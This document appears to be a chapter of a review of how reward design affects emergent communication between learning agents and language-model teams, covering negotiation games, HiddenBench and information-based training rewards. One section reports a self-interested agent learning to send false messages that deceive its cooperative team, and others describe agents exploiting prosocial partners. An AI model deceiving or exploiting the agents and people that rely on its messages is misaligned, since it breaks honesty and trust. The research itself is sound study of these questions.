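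For the listening bias, the method runs the listener's network twice, once with the real messages and once with blanks in their place. It rewards the listener when its action probabilities differ between the two runs, which pushes x and y apart and gives the speaker a reason to choose its signals carefully. Neither bias favours useful messages. Eccles and colleagues point out that most ways of reacting to a message make the listener's choices worse, and they rely on the task reward to turn the initial reactions into a good code.

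In their first experiment, the speaker and the listener each saw a different handwritten digit. The speaker could send one of 20 symbols, and both received a reward of 1 if the listener gave the correct sum of the two digits. Without communication, the best possible average reward was 0.1. The researchers counted a run as successful if its average reward ended above 0.2, and trained 50 pairs in each condition.

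| Added to the team reward | Successful runs | Average reward in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | – |
| Bonus for influencing the listener | 0% | – |
| Listening bias | 88% | 0.92 |
| Speaking bias | 98% | 0.99 |
| Both biases | 100% | 0.98 |

The order of events fits the explanation. With the listening bias, the speaker's potential gain from using the channel rose before the listener's, and with the speaking bias it rose after.

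The second experiment, Treasure Hunt, was a longer game in which one agent could find a treasure but not reach it, and the other could reach it but had to search. Without any bias, 28% of pairs learned to communicate usefully, compared with 64% with the listening bias, 84% with the speaking bias and 94% with both. Many pairs still found only a crude code. In a typical successful run, the first agent reported whether the treasure was in the rightmost of four tunnels, and if it wasn't, its partner had to search the other three.

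### A bonus for influencing others

Jaques and colleagues rewarded a speaker whenever its message changed what a listener was likely to do. The bonus is larger the more the listener's action probabilities after the actual message differ from their average over all the messages the speaker might have sent, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Suppose the speaker uses both signals equally often, and the listener takes action 1 with probability 0.9 after signal 1 and 0.1 after signal 2. Each message then earns the speaker a bonus of 0.53 bits. The bonus is zero if the listener ignores the signals, so it can't start a code in that case. The speaker could also earn the full 0.53 bits by choosing signals at random, because the bonus doesn't depend on the state.

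Jaques and colleagues expected the listener to prevent this, because it learned its actions only from its own points and was not rewarded for following messages that didn't help it. They tested the bonus with five agents in Cleanup and Harvest, the two apple-collecting games. Agents with the bonus collected a total of 166 points in Cleanup and 951 in Harvest, compared with 89 and 485 for ordinary selfish agents without a message channel. For most of training, they also did significantly better than agents that had a channel but no bonus.

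Agents that reacted more to messages tended to earn more reward themselves. The correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This suggests that the messages carried useful information, although more capable agents might have been better at both reacting to messages and earning reward.

The bonus did not clearly improve results in either of Eccles and colleagues' games. They suggest that in the digit task, the speaker never gained any influence to build on, and that the bonus gave it no reason to send different messages for different digits.

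### Separating the reward from the biases

In the digit experiment, every pair had the same team reward, so the biases must account for the difference between 0% and 100%. The incentive to communicate was also very large, since a full code would have raised the average reward from 0.1 to 1. A prosocial reward can therefore give agents a strong reason to communicate without leading them to do so. In Treasure Hunt, a team reward alone was enough for agents to learn to communicate, but only in about a quarter of runs.

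In Jaques and colleagues' experiment, agents learned to act from selfish rewards. In the setting that worked best for the game Cleanup, speakers learned their messages only from a bonus for influencing listeners, not from points in the game. Messages seem to have helped the group even though no agent's reward included another's gain. Listeners could benefit from accurate information, and they met the same speakers repeatedly, so a speaker that misled them risked losing its influence.

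Neither experiment varied the prosocial weight and the biases together, so neither shows whether a bias works equally well at every weight. Eccles and colleagues warn that when interests conflict, both biases could make an agent easier to exploit. A speaker that has to be informative may reveal its values to a rival, and a listener that has to react may follow a false claim.

### How much a learned code contains

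Agents that learn a code tend to send little more information than the task requires. Eugene Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Entropy Minimization in Emergent Languages*. In one of their games, the speaker saw eight random bits and the listener had to reproduce all of them. The listener already knew some of the bits, and the researchers varied how many. If it knew five, for example, the speaker needed to send only three. The information in the learned messages stayed close to this minimum, even though the speaker could have sent all eight bits without penalty.

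Such a minimal code differs from a partial code, which leaves out something the listener needs. In the item-division game, one bit about each unit captures most of the value of pooling, so agents with a team reward may learn to send very short messages. An observer who found only one bit in the symbols could not tell from that alone whether the agents had failed to learn a fuller code or had little use for one.

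## Negotiation experiments that vary the reward

Several research groups have trained agents on selfish and prosocial rewards and checked whether they communicate. The results are easy to misread because agents can score well without exchanging information, and can send informative messages that their partners ignore.

### How researchers detect communication

Researchers use four main tests:

- They train the same kind of agent with the message channels open and with them closed, and compare the scores. The score with every channel closed is the no-communication baseline.
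- They block or scramble the messages of trained agents and check whether the score falls.
- They train a separate program to predict an agent's private information from its messages.
- They change a message and measure how much the listener's behaviour changes.

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) separates two things that these tests can detect. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend on what it has seen or is about to do, and positive listening means that messages change what the receiver does. Communication needs both, but predicting private information from messages tests only for signalling.

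In their main experiment, the agents signalled without listening. Two agents played games with random payoffs that both could see, and each sent the other a symbol before acting. The symbols helped to predict the sender's next action. A measure of this link was 0.001 for random symbols and 0.20 for the trained agents in games with two actions. But agents scored just as high when, throughout training, the researchers replaced every message with a random symbol before it arrived, so that listeners could not have learned anything from the messages.

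The link arose because each agent chose its message and its action from the same internal layer. That layer had learned to separate situations by the action they called for, so almost any rule for choosing symbols from it would reveal the action. With a separate network for messages, the score dropped to 0.03. In the original design, changing the message had almost no effect on the receiver in 89% of the two-action games. The receiver could already work out from the payoffs what its partner was likely to do.

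Blocking messages after training can mislead in the other direction, by making an uninformative channel look useful. Suppose B has sent the symbol 3 in every game. The symbol carries no information, but A's network has never received any other symbol and may behave erratically when the 3 becomes a 0. Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend training agents from scratch with and without the channel. Lazaridou and Baroni warn that a channel also adds capacity to a network, which may help the agents learn even if they never communicate.

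Changing a message is a more direct test of whether an agent is listening. Lowe and colleagues proposed a measure much like Jaques and colleagues' influence bonus, based on how much the listener's action probabilities vary with the message. Researchers have to calculate it separately for each situation, because averaging can hide a message's effect. Suppose one agent always announces its action and the other picks the best reply. The best reply to "1" depends on the payoffs, so the announcements would seem to have no effect when averaged over many random games. Eccles and colleagues used a similar test in Treasure Hunt. When they took over the message channel partway through a game, the agent collecting the treasure reached the tunnel significantly faster, so it was acting on the messages.

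Agents that send signals, act on them and score well may still interpret the same signal differently. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), pairs of agents earned the maximum reward, but about half the time the sender would have acted differently than the receiver if it had received its own signal.

### The agents and channels of the 2018 study

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao and colleagues trained pairs of agents on the item-division game with two rewards and four channel settings. Each agent was a small neural network that, on its turn, saw the item pool, its own values, and its partner's last message and last proposal. It then chose whether to accept, which division to propose, and a message of up to six symbols from a vocabulary of eleven. The agents learned independently with REINFORCE and a bonus for varied behaviour. Selfish pairs trained on 500,000 batches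 of 128 games, or 64 million games in total. The reported scores are averages over 20 random seeds.

The researchers could open the symbol channel, the proposal channel, both or neither. They filled a closed channel with a fixed dummy symbol so that all the agents had the same network, which means a difference in capacity cannot explain the results. When the proposal channel was closed, agents still made proposals and the accepted proposal still decided the division, but the partner could not see a proposal before accepting it.

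The table shows the pairs' average share of the highest possible joint reward.

| | Selfish reward | Prosocial reward |
|---|---|---|
| All channels closed | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Symbol channel open | 0.75 | 0.99 |

With the channels closed, changing the reward raised the score by 0.18. Opening the symbol channel then added 0.04 for prosocial agents, so about four-fifths of the total gain came from changing the reward.

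For prosocial agents, the symbols recovered 0.04 of the remaining 0.05 and cut the standard deviation from 0.11 to 0.02. At least three-quarters of their games reached the optimum. For selfish agents, the difference between open and closed channels was only 0.02, much less than the standard deviation of 0.22. With the symbol channel open, selfish agents asked for all the items on every turn, and which agent got them varied at random.

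These scores are close to the benchmarks calculated earlier (73% for giving everything to one agent, 93% for the best silent rule and 100% for full pooling), but the two sets of numbers use different averages. Cao and colleagues divided the points in each game by that game's optimum and averaged the results, while the benchmarks divide average points by the average optimum. If a pair earned 10 out of 10 points in one game and 45 out of 90 in the next, the first method would give 75% and the second 55%.

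### Why the silent score was so high

The different averages don't explain why silent prosocial agents reached 0.95, more than the best silent rule should earn. In a pool with only one type of item, averaging game by game lowers that rule's score slightly, to about 0.91. Villanger and Bojesen (2023), in *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting*, simulated a similar game with divisible items and put the best score without communication at about 0.92.

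One possible explanation is that closing the channels did not stop all communication. After A makes a hidden proposal, B can either accept it or make a proposal of its own, and this choice can depend on B's values. For example, suppose they are dividing a single unit:

1. A proposes to keep the unit if it values it above 5, and otherwise to give it to B.
2. If B values the unit at 3 to 8, it accepts without seeing the proposal.
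3. If B's value is more extreme, B makes its own proposal, keeping the unit at a value of 9 or 10 and giving it away at 0, 1 or 2. A accepts.

B takes over the decision when its own value is a good indication of who should get the unit. The pair would average 6.71 points, the same as with a one-bit report. With several types of item, the gain would be smaller because B has to accept or reject the whole division.

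The turn counts fit this explanation. Prosocial pairs with closed channels took 2.27 turns on average, so B usually accepted at once but some games went on longer. The explanation is only a guess, because the average would look the same if a few pairs had made B the one who always decides. If it is right, the increase from 0.95 to 0.99 understates how much the agents gained from exchanging information.

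### Who spoke and what the messages contained

One transcript in the 2018 study uses the same draw as the worked example: four books, five hats and one ball. Agent A opened with the message 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and a hidden proposal to keep the hats and the ball. Agent B replied 6, 6, 6, 4, 7, 4. On its next turn, A repeated its message but no longer asked for the ball, which raised the joint total from 72 to 73. B's hidden proposal had also been the best division, so A could have reached 73 by accepting it unseen.

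Agent A typically sent almost no information, while agent B used a wide range of symbols. To find out what information the symbols carried, Cao and colleagues trained classifiers to predict each agent's values and the accepted proposal from the messages and the item pool. The table shows how often the predictions were correct.

| Pair | A's values | B's values | Accepted proposal | Accepted proposal, from the pool alone |
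|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 21% | 25% | 94% | 94% |
| Prosocial | 26% | 81% | 80% | 57% |
| Chance | 20% | 20% | 17% | – |

The classifier predicted selfish agents' proposals with 94% accuracy because these agents always ask for everything, not because of their messages. For prosocial agents, the messages raised the accuracy for proposals from 57% to 80%. The messages revealed most of B's values but hardly any of A's. B was telling A its values, and A was using them to work out the division. The pairs took 3.71 turns on average, which fits a short routine in which A opens, B reports its values, A proposes a division and B accepts.

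B's reports seem to have been more detailed than the task required. The six-group report described earlier is enough for a perfect division, but if all eleven values are equally likely, it would let a classifier name the exact value only 55% of the time. This comparison is rough, because chance accuracy with eleven equally likely values should be about 9%, not the reported 20%. The agents were not penalized for longer messages, so they had no strong reason to send less information.

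Each agent in this study also chose its messages and proposals from the same internal layer, the feature that produced empty signalling for Lowe and colleagues, so the 81% isn't enough to establish communication. But A had the same kind of network and its messages revealed almost nothing, so the design does not automatically produce informative symbols. The rise in score from 0.95 to 0.99 is better evidence, because B's symbols could only have raised it if A was using them. A more direct test would have been to replace B's message with one from another game and check whether A changed its proposal.

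### Open proposals

Selfish agents learned to negotiate when they could see each other's proposals. They reached 0.87 of the joint optimum with both the proposal and symbol channels open, compared with 0.77 with both closed. They gained more from open proposals than prosocial agents gained from symbols.

In one transcript, the pool had five units of the first item, five of the second and one of the third. A valued them at 8, 7 and 1 points per unit, and B valued them at 8, 3 and 2. A began with an impossible request for four units of the third item. B asked for four of the first and two of the second, A countered, and B then asked for four of the first and one of the second. If A accepted this offer, A got 37 points and B got 35, for a total of 72 out of a possible 77.

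The same channel did not help prosocial agents. They scored 0.95 with neither channel open, 0.93 with open proposals alone and 0.92 with both channels open. Cao and colleagues suspected a learning problem. A proposal already serves as an offer in the game, so agents easily settle into that use and don't discover that it could also carry information about their values. An agent that signals with a proposal also risks having its partner accept it. Having too few turns was probably not the main obstacle, since the code described earlier could reach 99.7% of the optimum in four turns, the shortest possible limit.

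The researchers also trained agents with a fixed limit of ten turns. With selfish agents, this gave A an advantage because it could wait until the ninth turn and then make a lopsided offer that B had to accept or get nothing. The main experiments used a random limit for this reason.

| Channels open | Selfish, ten turns | Prosocial, random limit | Prosocial, ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
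| Symbols | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Proposals | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

With a limit of ten turns, prosocial agents that could see proposals beat the no-communication baseline. They also used about nine turns instead of three, and Cao and colleagues concluded that they were slowly learning to use proposals as messages. But much of their advantage came from the baseline's fall to 0.85. At least three-quarters of the silent games scored 0.90 or more, so a minority of very bad games, perhaps without any deal, must have pulled the average down. The agents that could see proposals scored only 0.01 more than silent agents did under the random turn limit. The agents with symbols also did worse with ten turns than with the random limit, although they could have used the same code in both.

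### A community of selfish and prosocial agents

In a third experiment, one fixed agent learned to negotiate with a community of ten partners. Either one or five of the partners were prosocial, and the rest were selfish. In some runs, the fixed agent saw a name tag that identified its partner. The researchers then tested the fixed agent against the prosocial partners only.

Name tags helped a selfish agent exploit prosocial partners. When it moved first, could exchange only proposals, and had one prosocial partner in the community, it earned 81% of its maximum possible points without tags and 96% with them. With five prosocial partners, it earned 82% without tags and 100% with them. When only the symbol channel was open, it earned at least 97% even without tags. Partners then had to accept its proposals without seeing them, and prosocial partners prefer even a greedy deal to none.

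When the fixed agent was prosocial, a language developed only in the setting where the fixed agent moved first, half of its partners were prosocial, only the symbol channel was open and there were no name tags. The group scored 0.98 in that setting. With tags, the agents did not develop a language. Cao and colleagues suggested that the tags led them into a poor local optimum, because an agent that can recognize its prosocial partners by name has less reason to attend to their symbols. Without tags, the symbols may be an agent's only early clue to what kind of partner it faces, and once it attends to them for that reason, it can also learn what they reveal about the items.

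The evidence for this explanation is weak. It comes from a single setting, and the group with tags scored 0.97, almost as much as the group with a language. Both groups scored above the 0.95 baseline, set by pairs that had trained only with each other. The groups therefore differed in how they used symbols but hardly in their scores.

The partners in the group with a language did not all use the same language. When the researchers ranked each prosocial partner's pairs of adjacent symbols by how often it used them and compared the rankings, the correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.27. The fixed agent therefore learned to handle several languages without being told which partner was speaking.

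### A similar game with a shared reward

The study's conclusion about cooperation spread widely. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of the field, states that "cooperation is crucial for communication to arise" and cites the 2018 result among its examples. Later experiments have tested both the claim that prosocial agents learn to communicate and the claim that selfish ones do not.

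Villanger and Bojesen tested the first half in their game with divisible items. Both agents received the same joint reward and could not see each other's proposals. The agents exchanged messages made of continuous numbers instead of symbols and lost a point if they failed to agree. The researchers ran each version 30 times and reported the average score of the best batch in each run.

| Training | No gradients through the channel | Gradients through the channel |
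|---|---|---|
| Joint reward only | 0.951 | 0.942 |
| Joint reward and a speaking bias | 0.986 | 0.979 |

The best score without communication was about 0.92. Agents with only the joint reward closed between a quarter and two-fifths of the gap between that score and a perfect one, and agents with the bias closed around four-fifths of it. These figures overstate typical performance because learning was unstable and they come from the best batch. The joint reward alone led to much less communication than in the 2018 study, but the games differ in too many ways for us to know why.

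The bias mattered more in a second game, in which one agent had to guide another to a hidden sequence of letters. Without messages, the best score was 0.11. With discrete symbols, agents scored 0.69 with the joint reward alone and 0.78 when the bias was added. With continuous messages and gradients passed through the channel, the bias raised the score from 0.78 to 0.92.

### Partly competing agents

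Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, tested the second half of the claim with a modified sender-receiver game that let them vary how far the two agents' interests conflicted. Partly competing agents learned to communicate using ordinary learning methods, and they communicated less as the conflict grew. This result is closer to what cheap-talk theory broadly predicts than a strict requirement for cooperation is.

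The researchers also returned to the item-division game with selfish agents but could not reproduce the original result for the symbol channel. In their version, agent A gained by hiding its information, so communicating did not benefit both agents. After they changed the rule for ending the game, selfish agents did learn to communicate. The selfish agents' failure in 2018 may therefore have depended on the rules of that game as well as on the reward.

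Noukhovitch and colleagues also distinguished communication from manipulation. If B tricks A into giving up the ball, B's message has changed A's behaviour, so it would pass a test for listening. When agents compete, researchers also need to check whether listening benefits the listener.

The ever-changing messages in *The Algorithmic Advantage* also suggest that learning agents can communicate even when their interests conflict. In simulations where the receiver always made the best response to the sender's current policy, agents with conflicting interests both did better than in the best equilibrium of the Crawford–Sobel model. When agents share interests, any stable outcome under the paper's standard settings achieves at least 98% of the possible benefit from communication.

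### Agents that choose when to speak

In the 2018 negotiation study, agents had to send something on every turn. *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018) describes a system, IC3Net, in which agents decide whether to communicate. Each agent has a gate that it can open or close at every step. When the gate is open, the other agents receive its internal state, a list of numbers that summarizes what it has seen.

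They studied the gate in a game where predators with limited vision search a grid for a stationary prey. A predator loses 0.05 per step until it finds the prey. It then earns a reward on each step that depends on n, the number of predators that have reached the prey:

- In the cooperative version, each earns 0.05 × n, so a predator gains when others join it.
- In the mixed version, each earns 0.05 whatever the others do.
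- In the competitive version, each earns 0.05/n, so a predator loses when others join it.

Cooperative predators kept the gate open almost all the time. Competitive predators rarely opened it, and shared information only while they were still searching for the prey, when sharing could help them too. The prey, which earned a reward for each step before a predator reached it, learned to stay silent in every version.

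In all three versions, each agent trained on its own reward. Singh and colleagues varied how that reward depended on the other agents' success, which gives an agent an incentive similar to that of a prosocial weight. In the competitive version, the predators would still do best as a group by sharing the prey's location. With three predators, their total reward is −0.05 per step when one has found the prey and the others are still searching, and 0.05 when all three have found it. But the first predator's own reward falls from 0.05 to 0.017 when the others find the prey, so it doesn't share the location.

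The set-up limits what we can conclude about independent agents. An agent could withhold its internal state but could not choose to send a false one. All the agents, including the prey, shared one set of network weights, so training one agent to stay silent affected the others. As a result, the prey took longer to fall silent when the predators were talking constantly.

Singh and colleagues also compared individual rewards with a team average in a traffic game, where cars that could see only their own position had to cross junctions without colliding. They kept every gate open in this game, so the first two rows of the table differ mainly in the reward. The figures are success rates over five runs.

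| Training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward, with messages | 93% | 89% | 72% |
| Team average, with messages | 93% | 54% | 50% |
| Individual reward, no messages | 30% | 3% | 35% |
| Team average, no messages | 30% | 3% | 47% |

When agents could send messages, those rewarded individually did as well as those given the team's average reward in the easy version and much better in the other two, probably because each agent could tell more easily which of its actions had helped. The drivers' interests overlapped, since a collision is bad for everyone in it, so they had reason to use the shared information without being rewarded for each other's gains. Without messages, the team's average reward worked better in the hard version and made no difference in the others.

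### A self-interested agent in a cooperative team

Agents trained to rely on each other are vulnerable if one agent's objective changes. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of communicating agents to maximize the sum of their rewards. They then replaced one agent with another that learned to maximize only its own reward, while the other agents' policies stayed fixed.

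The experiments used three tasks on a grid. In two of them, six agents earned points for each new cell they visited, so any cell one agent covered was lost to the others. In the third, sixteen agents had to reach their own goals through narrow spaces. The self-interested agent earned 128%, 229% and 112% more when it could send messages than when it could not. A decoder could recover the cooperative agents' observations from their messages, but it produced false observations from the self-interested agent's messages, such as a wrong map of the cells that agent had covered.

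Multiplying the reported averages by the number of agents gives the joint welfare in each case.

| Situation | Coverage | Split coverage | Path planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully cooperative team | 403 | 317 | 466 |
| One self-interested agent, unable to send messages | 339 | 265 | 438 |
| One self-interested agent, sending messages | 332 | 265 | 171 |
| The same, after the team relearned | 337 | 264 | 412 |

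In the two coverage tasks, the false messages hardly changed the total and mostly moved points from the team to the agent that sent the messages. In path planning, they cut the total by more than half, because agents that block each other all lose time.

The deception stopped working when the other agents could learn again. They recovered most of their losses, and the self-interested agent earned less than it had when it could not send messages. In the coverage task, for example, its return fell from 104 to 33, compared with 46 without messages. When the agents worked in separate areas and did not compete for cells, the ability to send false messages made no difference to the results.

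### Giving the sender a share of the listener's reward

A more recent experiment, in Sreenivas and Larson's *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026), varies the sender's stake in the listener's success. A professor recommends students to a recruiter, in a setup much like the earlier example of the prosecutor and the judge. One student in three is strong. The recruiter gains 1 for hiring a strong student and loses 1 for hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 for any hire. Like the prosecutor, the professor commits to a reporting rule in advance, so the messages are not cheap talk.

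In theory, the professor should recommend every strong student and half of the weak ones. Learning agents came close to this. The professor settled on two policies. In one, it recommended all strong students and 45% of weak ones. The other was the same except that the meanings of the two signals were swapped.

Sreenivas and Larson then let the professor claim a share c of the recruiter's reward. They show that complete honesty becomes the sender's best policy when c exceeds a threshold, which depends on how far the two agents' interests conflict. In the letter example, getting a weak student hired is worth 1 − c to the professor, so the incentive to lie disappears only at c = 1, when the professor values the recruiter's points as much as its own, as it would with a team reward. In games with less conflict, a smaller share is enough. As in a reward exchange, whatever the sender gains from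 the contract comes out of the listener's reward.

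## Language-model teams trained on a shared outcome

Language models start training with a language their partners already understand, so they don't have to invent a code and are less likely to fall into babbling. A shared reward is less certain to change how the agents behave. They may still keep relevant facts to themselves, fail to ask for information they lack, or ignore what their partners tell them.

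### Negotiating in English

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, trained GPT-3.5 on the books-and-hats game that people had played in English. Each agent's reward was its own points plus λ times its partner's. They tried λ = 0 (a selfish reward), λ = 1 (a team reward) and λ = −1, which subtracted the partner's points from the agent's own.

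In each round of training, two copies of the model played 500 games. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the dialogues in which an agent earned more than the average reward, and repeated this for up to ten rounds. The table shows how the model did against a copy of itself before and after training.

| | Selfish reward | Team reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward per agent | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.7 → 12.1 |
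| Joint welfare (highest possible average: 15) | 0.8 → 11.6 | 0.7 → 12.1 |
| Games that ended in a deal | 6.8% → 96.4% | 6.8% → 91.0% |
| Games with a Pareto-optimal deal | 2.2% → 46.0% | 5.8% → 89.6% |
| Inconsistent messages | 27% → 6% | 24% → 4% |

The rewards in the first row are on different scales, because a team reward already includes both agents' points. The two kinds of agents achieved almost the same joint welfare, partly because agents with the team reward failed to agree slightly more often. When they did reach a deal, they earned about 13.3 points between them, compared with 12.0 for selfish agents.

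Most of the improvement came from learning to play the game at all. The untrained model often invented items, broke the rules or made proposals that contradicted what it had just agreed to. When selfish models played against people, their scores rose with training, but this trend disappeared once Liao and colleagues excluded games that ended without a deal. GPT-4 averaged 8.8 with the team reward without any training on the game. A current model would probably gain much less from the same training.

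Dialogues became much longer with the team reward, and the agents often listed their exact values for the items. With the selfish reward, dialogues became shorter. Liao and colleagues suggest that the team reward gives agents an incentive to share everything. They suggest that selfish dialogues became shorter because agents that argued for too long often failed to agree, and the training filter removed those games.

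Liao and colleagues noticed the agents disclosing values but did not count how often, and they did not train any agents without the message channel. In the similar game analysed earlier, perfect communication accounted for only a few per cent of the total, so the longer dialogues may have added little to the score. They also caused problems with human partners, who sometimes did not read overly long messages in full. Models with the team reward reached a deal with people in 64.0% of games, compared with 76.5% for selfish models.

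Selfish agents also came to send mostly accurate messages. The researchers asked GPT-4 to flag messages that misstated an agent's values, proposed an impossible division or contradicted an agreement. The rate of flagged messages fell under both rewards. However, the measure counts honest mistakes as well as lies, so it doesn't show how much deliberate deception there was before or after training.

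With the strictly competitive reward, one agent's gain is always the other's loss, so a rational listener has no reason to believe anything the speaker wants it to believe. Agents trained with this reward learned to reach agreements with copies of themselves but did no better against GPT-4.

A shared reward can also shorten conversations if it penalizes redundant messages. Qiu, Xu and Yue (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization*, used a joint reward for quality and speed, minus such a penalty, to train teams to write documents. Those teams took 8.3 turns on average, compared with 10.6 without the penalty and 12.1 when each agent had only a local reward. The paper gives few details of the local reward, so the last comparison is hard to interpret.

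### Hidden-profile tasks

The books-and-hats game is a weak test of information pooling because agents can do well without it. In the 1980s, social psychologists designed a harder test, the hidden-profile task, to study discussions between people. Every member of a group knows shared facts that favour a wrong answer. Each member also has facts that nobody else knows, and these reveal the right answer only when combined.

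Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four agents must choose where to evacuate. All four know that a bridge leads to West City, where hotels have supplies, and that a tunnel leads to East Town, which has shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has only a school without privacy, and that a mudslide has blocked its walking trails, though not its driveway. Each agent then has one more fact:

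- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The first two facts together mean that the bridge is about to flood, and the last two suggest that the tunnel is impassable. North Hill is therefore the right choice, but no agent can work this out alone. In three tasks of this kind, GPT-4.1 agents were right 0.8% of the time before they talked, far below chance. An agent with all the facts was right 73.3% of the time. The agents therefore have much to gain from pooling their facts, as in the earlier lock game.

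Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 usually solved it with all the facts and usually failed with one agent's share of them. Across 15 models, groups that could discuss the problem averaged 30.1%, compared with 80.7% for single agents with every fact. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67.1% in groups and 98.1% alone with all the facts. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

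The researchers changed how agents discussed 18 of the tasks to find out whether the agents were failing to share facts or failing to use them. The table shows how often agents chose correctly.

| Discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarizes each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents exchange key facts and doubts, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
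| Every agent's facts go into its first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

In the last version, the program automatically added all of an agent's facts to its first message. The agents then nearly always found the right answer, which means they could combine the facts once they had them. In the third version, each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong. This worked almost as well for GPT-4.1, although nobody told the agents that their information differed.

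Instructions alone helped less. On the three initial tasks, GPT-4.1 agents scored 23.3% in an ordinary discussion and 24.2% when the prompt told them to be very cooperative. Telling them that they had different information raised the score to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%.

These agents had no conflict of interest, and asking them to cooperate more made almost no difference. Their main problem seems to have been that they didn't know which of their facts were new to the others. An agent that wants its group to succeed has no reason to repeat something it thinks everyone knows. A prosocial reward can give an agent a motive to share a fact, but the agent must also recognize that a listener lacks it.

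Larger groups did worse. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, although most group sizes were tested on only a handful of tasks. People find such tasks difficult too. In the three initial tasks, the accuracy of human groups rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after, while people with all the facts scored 60.4%.

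### Rewarding messages for the information they add

HiddenBench tests how models behave when prompted, so it can't show whether training on a shared outcome would fix the problem. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, compared such training with a method called CoSIR, which rewards each message for what it tells the listeners. (This is a different group from the one that developed C3.)

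The training task is simple enough that a program can calculate the value of every fact. A table gives each of four options a rating of −1, 0 or +1 on five attributes, and the best option has the highest total. Two to four agents each see part of the table, discuss it in ordinary language and then choose an option privately.

For each agent, the program works out the probability that each option is the best, given the ratings the agent has seen or heard. It then calculates the team's surprisal:

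−Σ log₂ P(correct option, given what agent i knows),

where the sum covers all the agents. Surprisal is measured in bits and falls as the agents get better evidence for the correct option. The value of a message is the amount by which it lowers the team's surprisal.

For example, suppose only agent 1 knows that option A's safety rating is +1. If agents 2 and 3 hear this, the probability each assigns to the correct option rises from 1/4 to 1/2. Surprisal falls from 2 bits to 1 for each agent, so the message is worth 2 bits in total. If agent 3 already knew the rating, the message would be worth 1 bit, and if both agents already knew it, the message would be worth nothing.

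The actual training reward in this example is 1.39. The program multiplies the value by 0.7, because each listener has a 30% chance of missing an ordinary message, and subtracts 0.01 to discourage repetition. Several other rules matter:

- A statement earns a positive reward only if it is correct and the speaker had evidence for it, so a lucky invention earns nothing.
- A true statement never loses reward for making the right answer look less likely. The best option may have one poor rating, and hearing that rating first can mislead the others for a while.
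- An agent that asks for a missing rating is rewarded for the bits that a truthful answer would add, up to a limit of 2.
- Listeners are rewarded for choosing an option that fits the evidence they have and for adding up the ratings correctly.

The credit methods described earlier give a message no credit if the listener ignores it. CoSIR instead calculates what an ideal listener would learn from the message, so a useful statement can earn a reward before the actual listeners respond to it. CoSIR's reward depends on whether the message makes the correct option more likely, whereas the influence bonus of Jaques and colleagues rewarded any change in the listener's behaviour.

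The comparison method, outcome-only training, used the same table game and starting models but rewarded agents only for the team's final result. Chen and colleagues then tested all the models on seven tasks not used in training, including HiddenBench. The table shows the average scores, in per cent, over four test runs.

| Model | Test | Untrained | Outcome only | CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | HiddenBench | 64.2 | 67.3 | 75.0 |
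| Qwen3-8B | Average of seven tasks | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | HiddenBench | 64.6 | 66.5 | 71.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | Average of seven tasks | 47.6 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | HiddenBench | 33.9 | 41.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Average of seven tasks | 29.7 | 30.2 | 33.7 |

Outcome-only training helped a little on average, and CoSIR helped more. For Gemma, outcome-only training was slightly better than CoSIR on HiddenBench, but the difference was smaller than the variation between test runs. The gains from outcome-only training for the two Qwen models were also smaller than that variation. We can't compare these scores directly with those in the previous section, because Chen and colleagues counted a group's majority vote, while Li and colleagues averaged the individual answers.

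The outcome reward already gave the agents a reason to share useful facts, since better-informed teams choose correctly more often. CoSIR mainly made it clearer which statements had helped. It also gave much more feedback, scoring up to 16 alternative messages at every turn, while outcome-only training gave one result per discussion. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from measuring information and how much came from more detailed feedback of any kind.

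Chen and colleagues measured disclosure for untrained models and for models trained with CoSIR, but not for models trained on outcomes alone, so their results do not show whether outcome-only training made agents disclose more. With CoSIR, the share of private facts that agents stated on HiddenBench rose from 68.5% to 74.3% for Qwen3-8B, from 24.5% to 33.9% for Qwen3-4B and from 9.9% to 15.3% for Gemma.

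These percentages are hard to interpret. Before training, the two Qwen models scored almost the same on HiddenBench, even though the larger one appeared to disclose nearly three times as many facts. The measure counts a fact as disclosed only if at least 60% of its main words appear in the agent's message, so it may miss paraphrased facts. When a language model judged whole conversations from three of the tasks, it found that agents withheld information about as often after training as before (18.7% and 18.5% of conversations) but ignored a teammate's input less often (22.8%, down from 26.3%).

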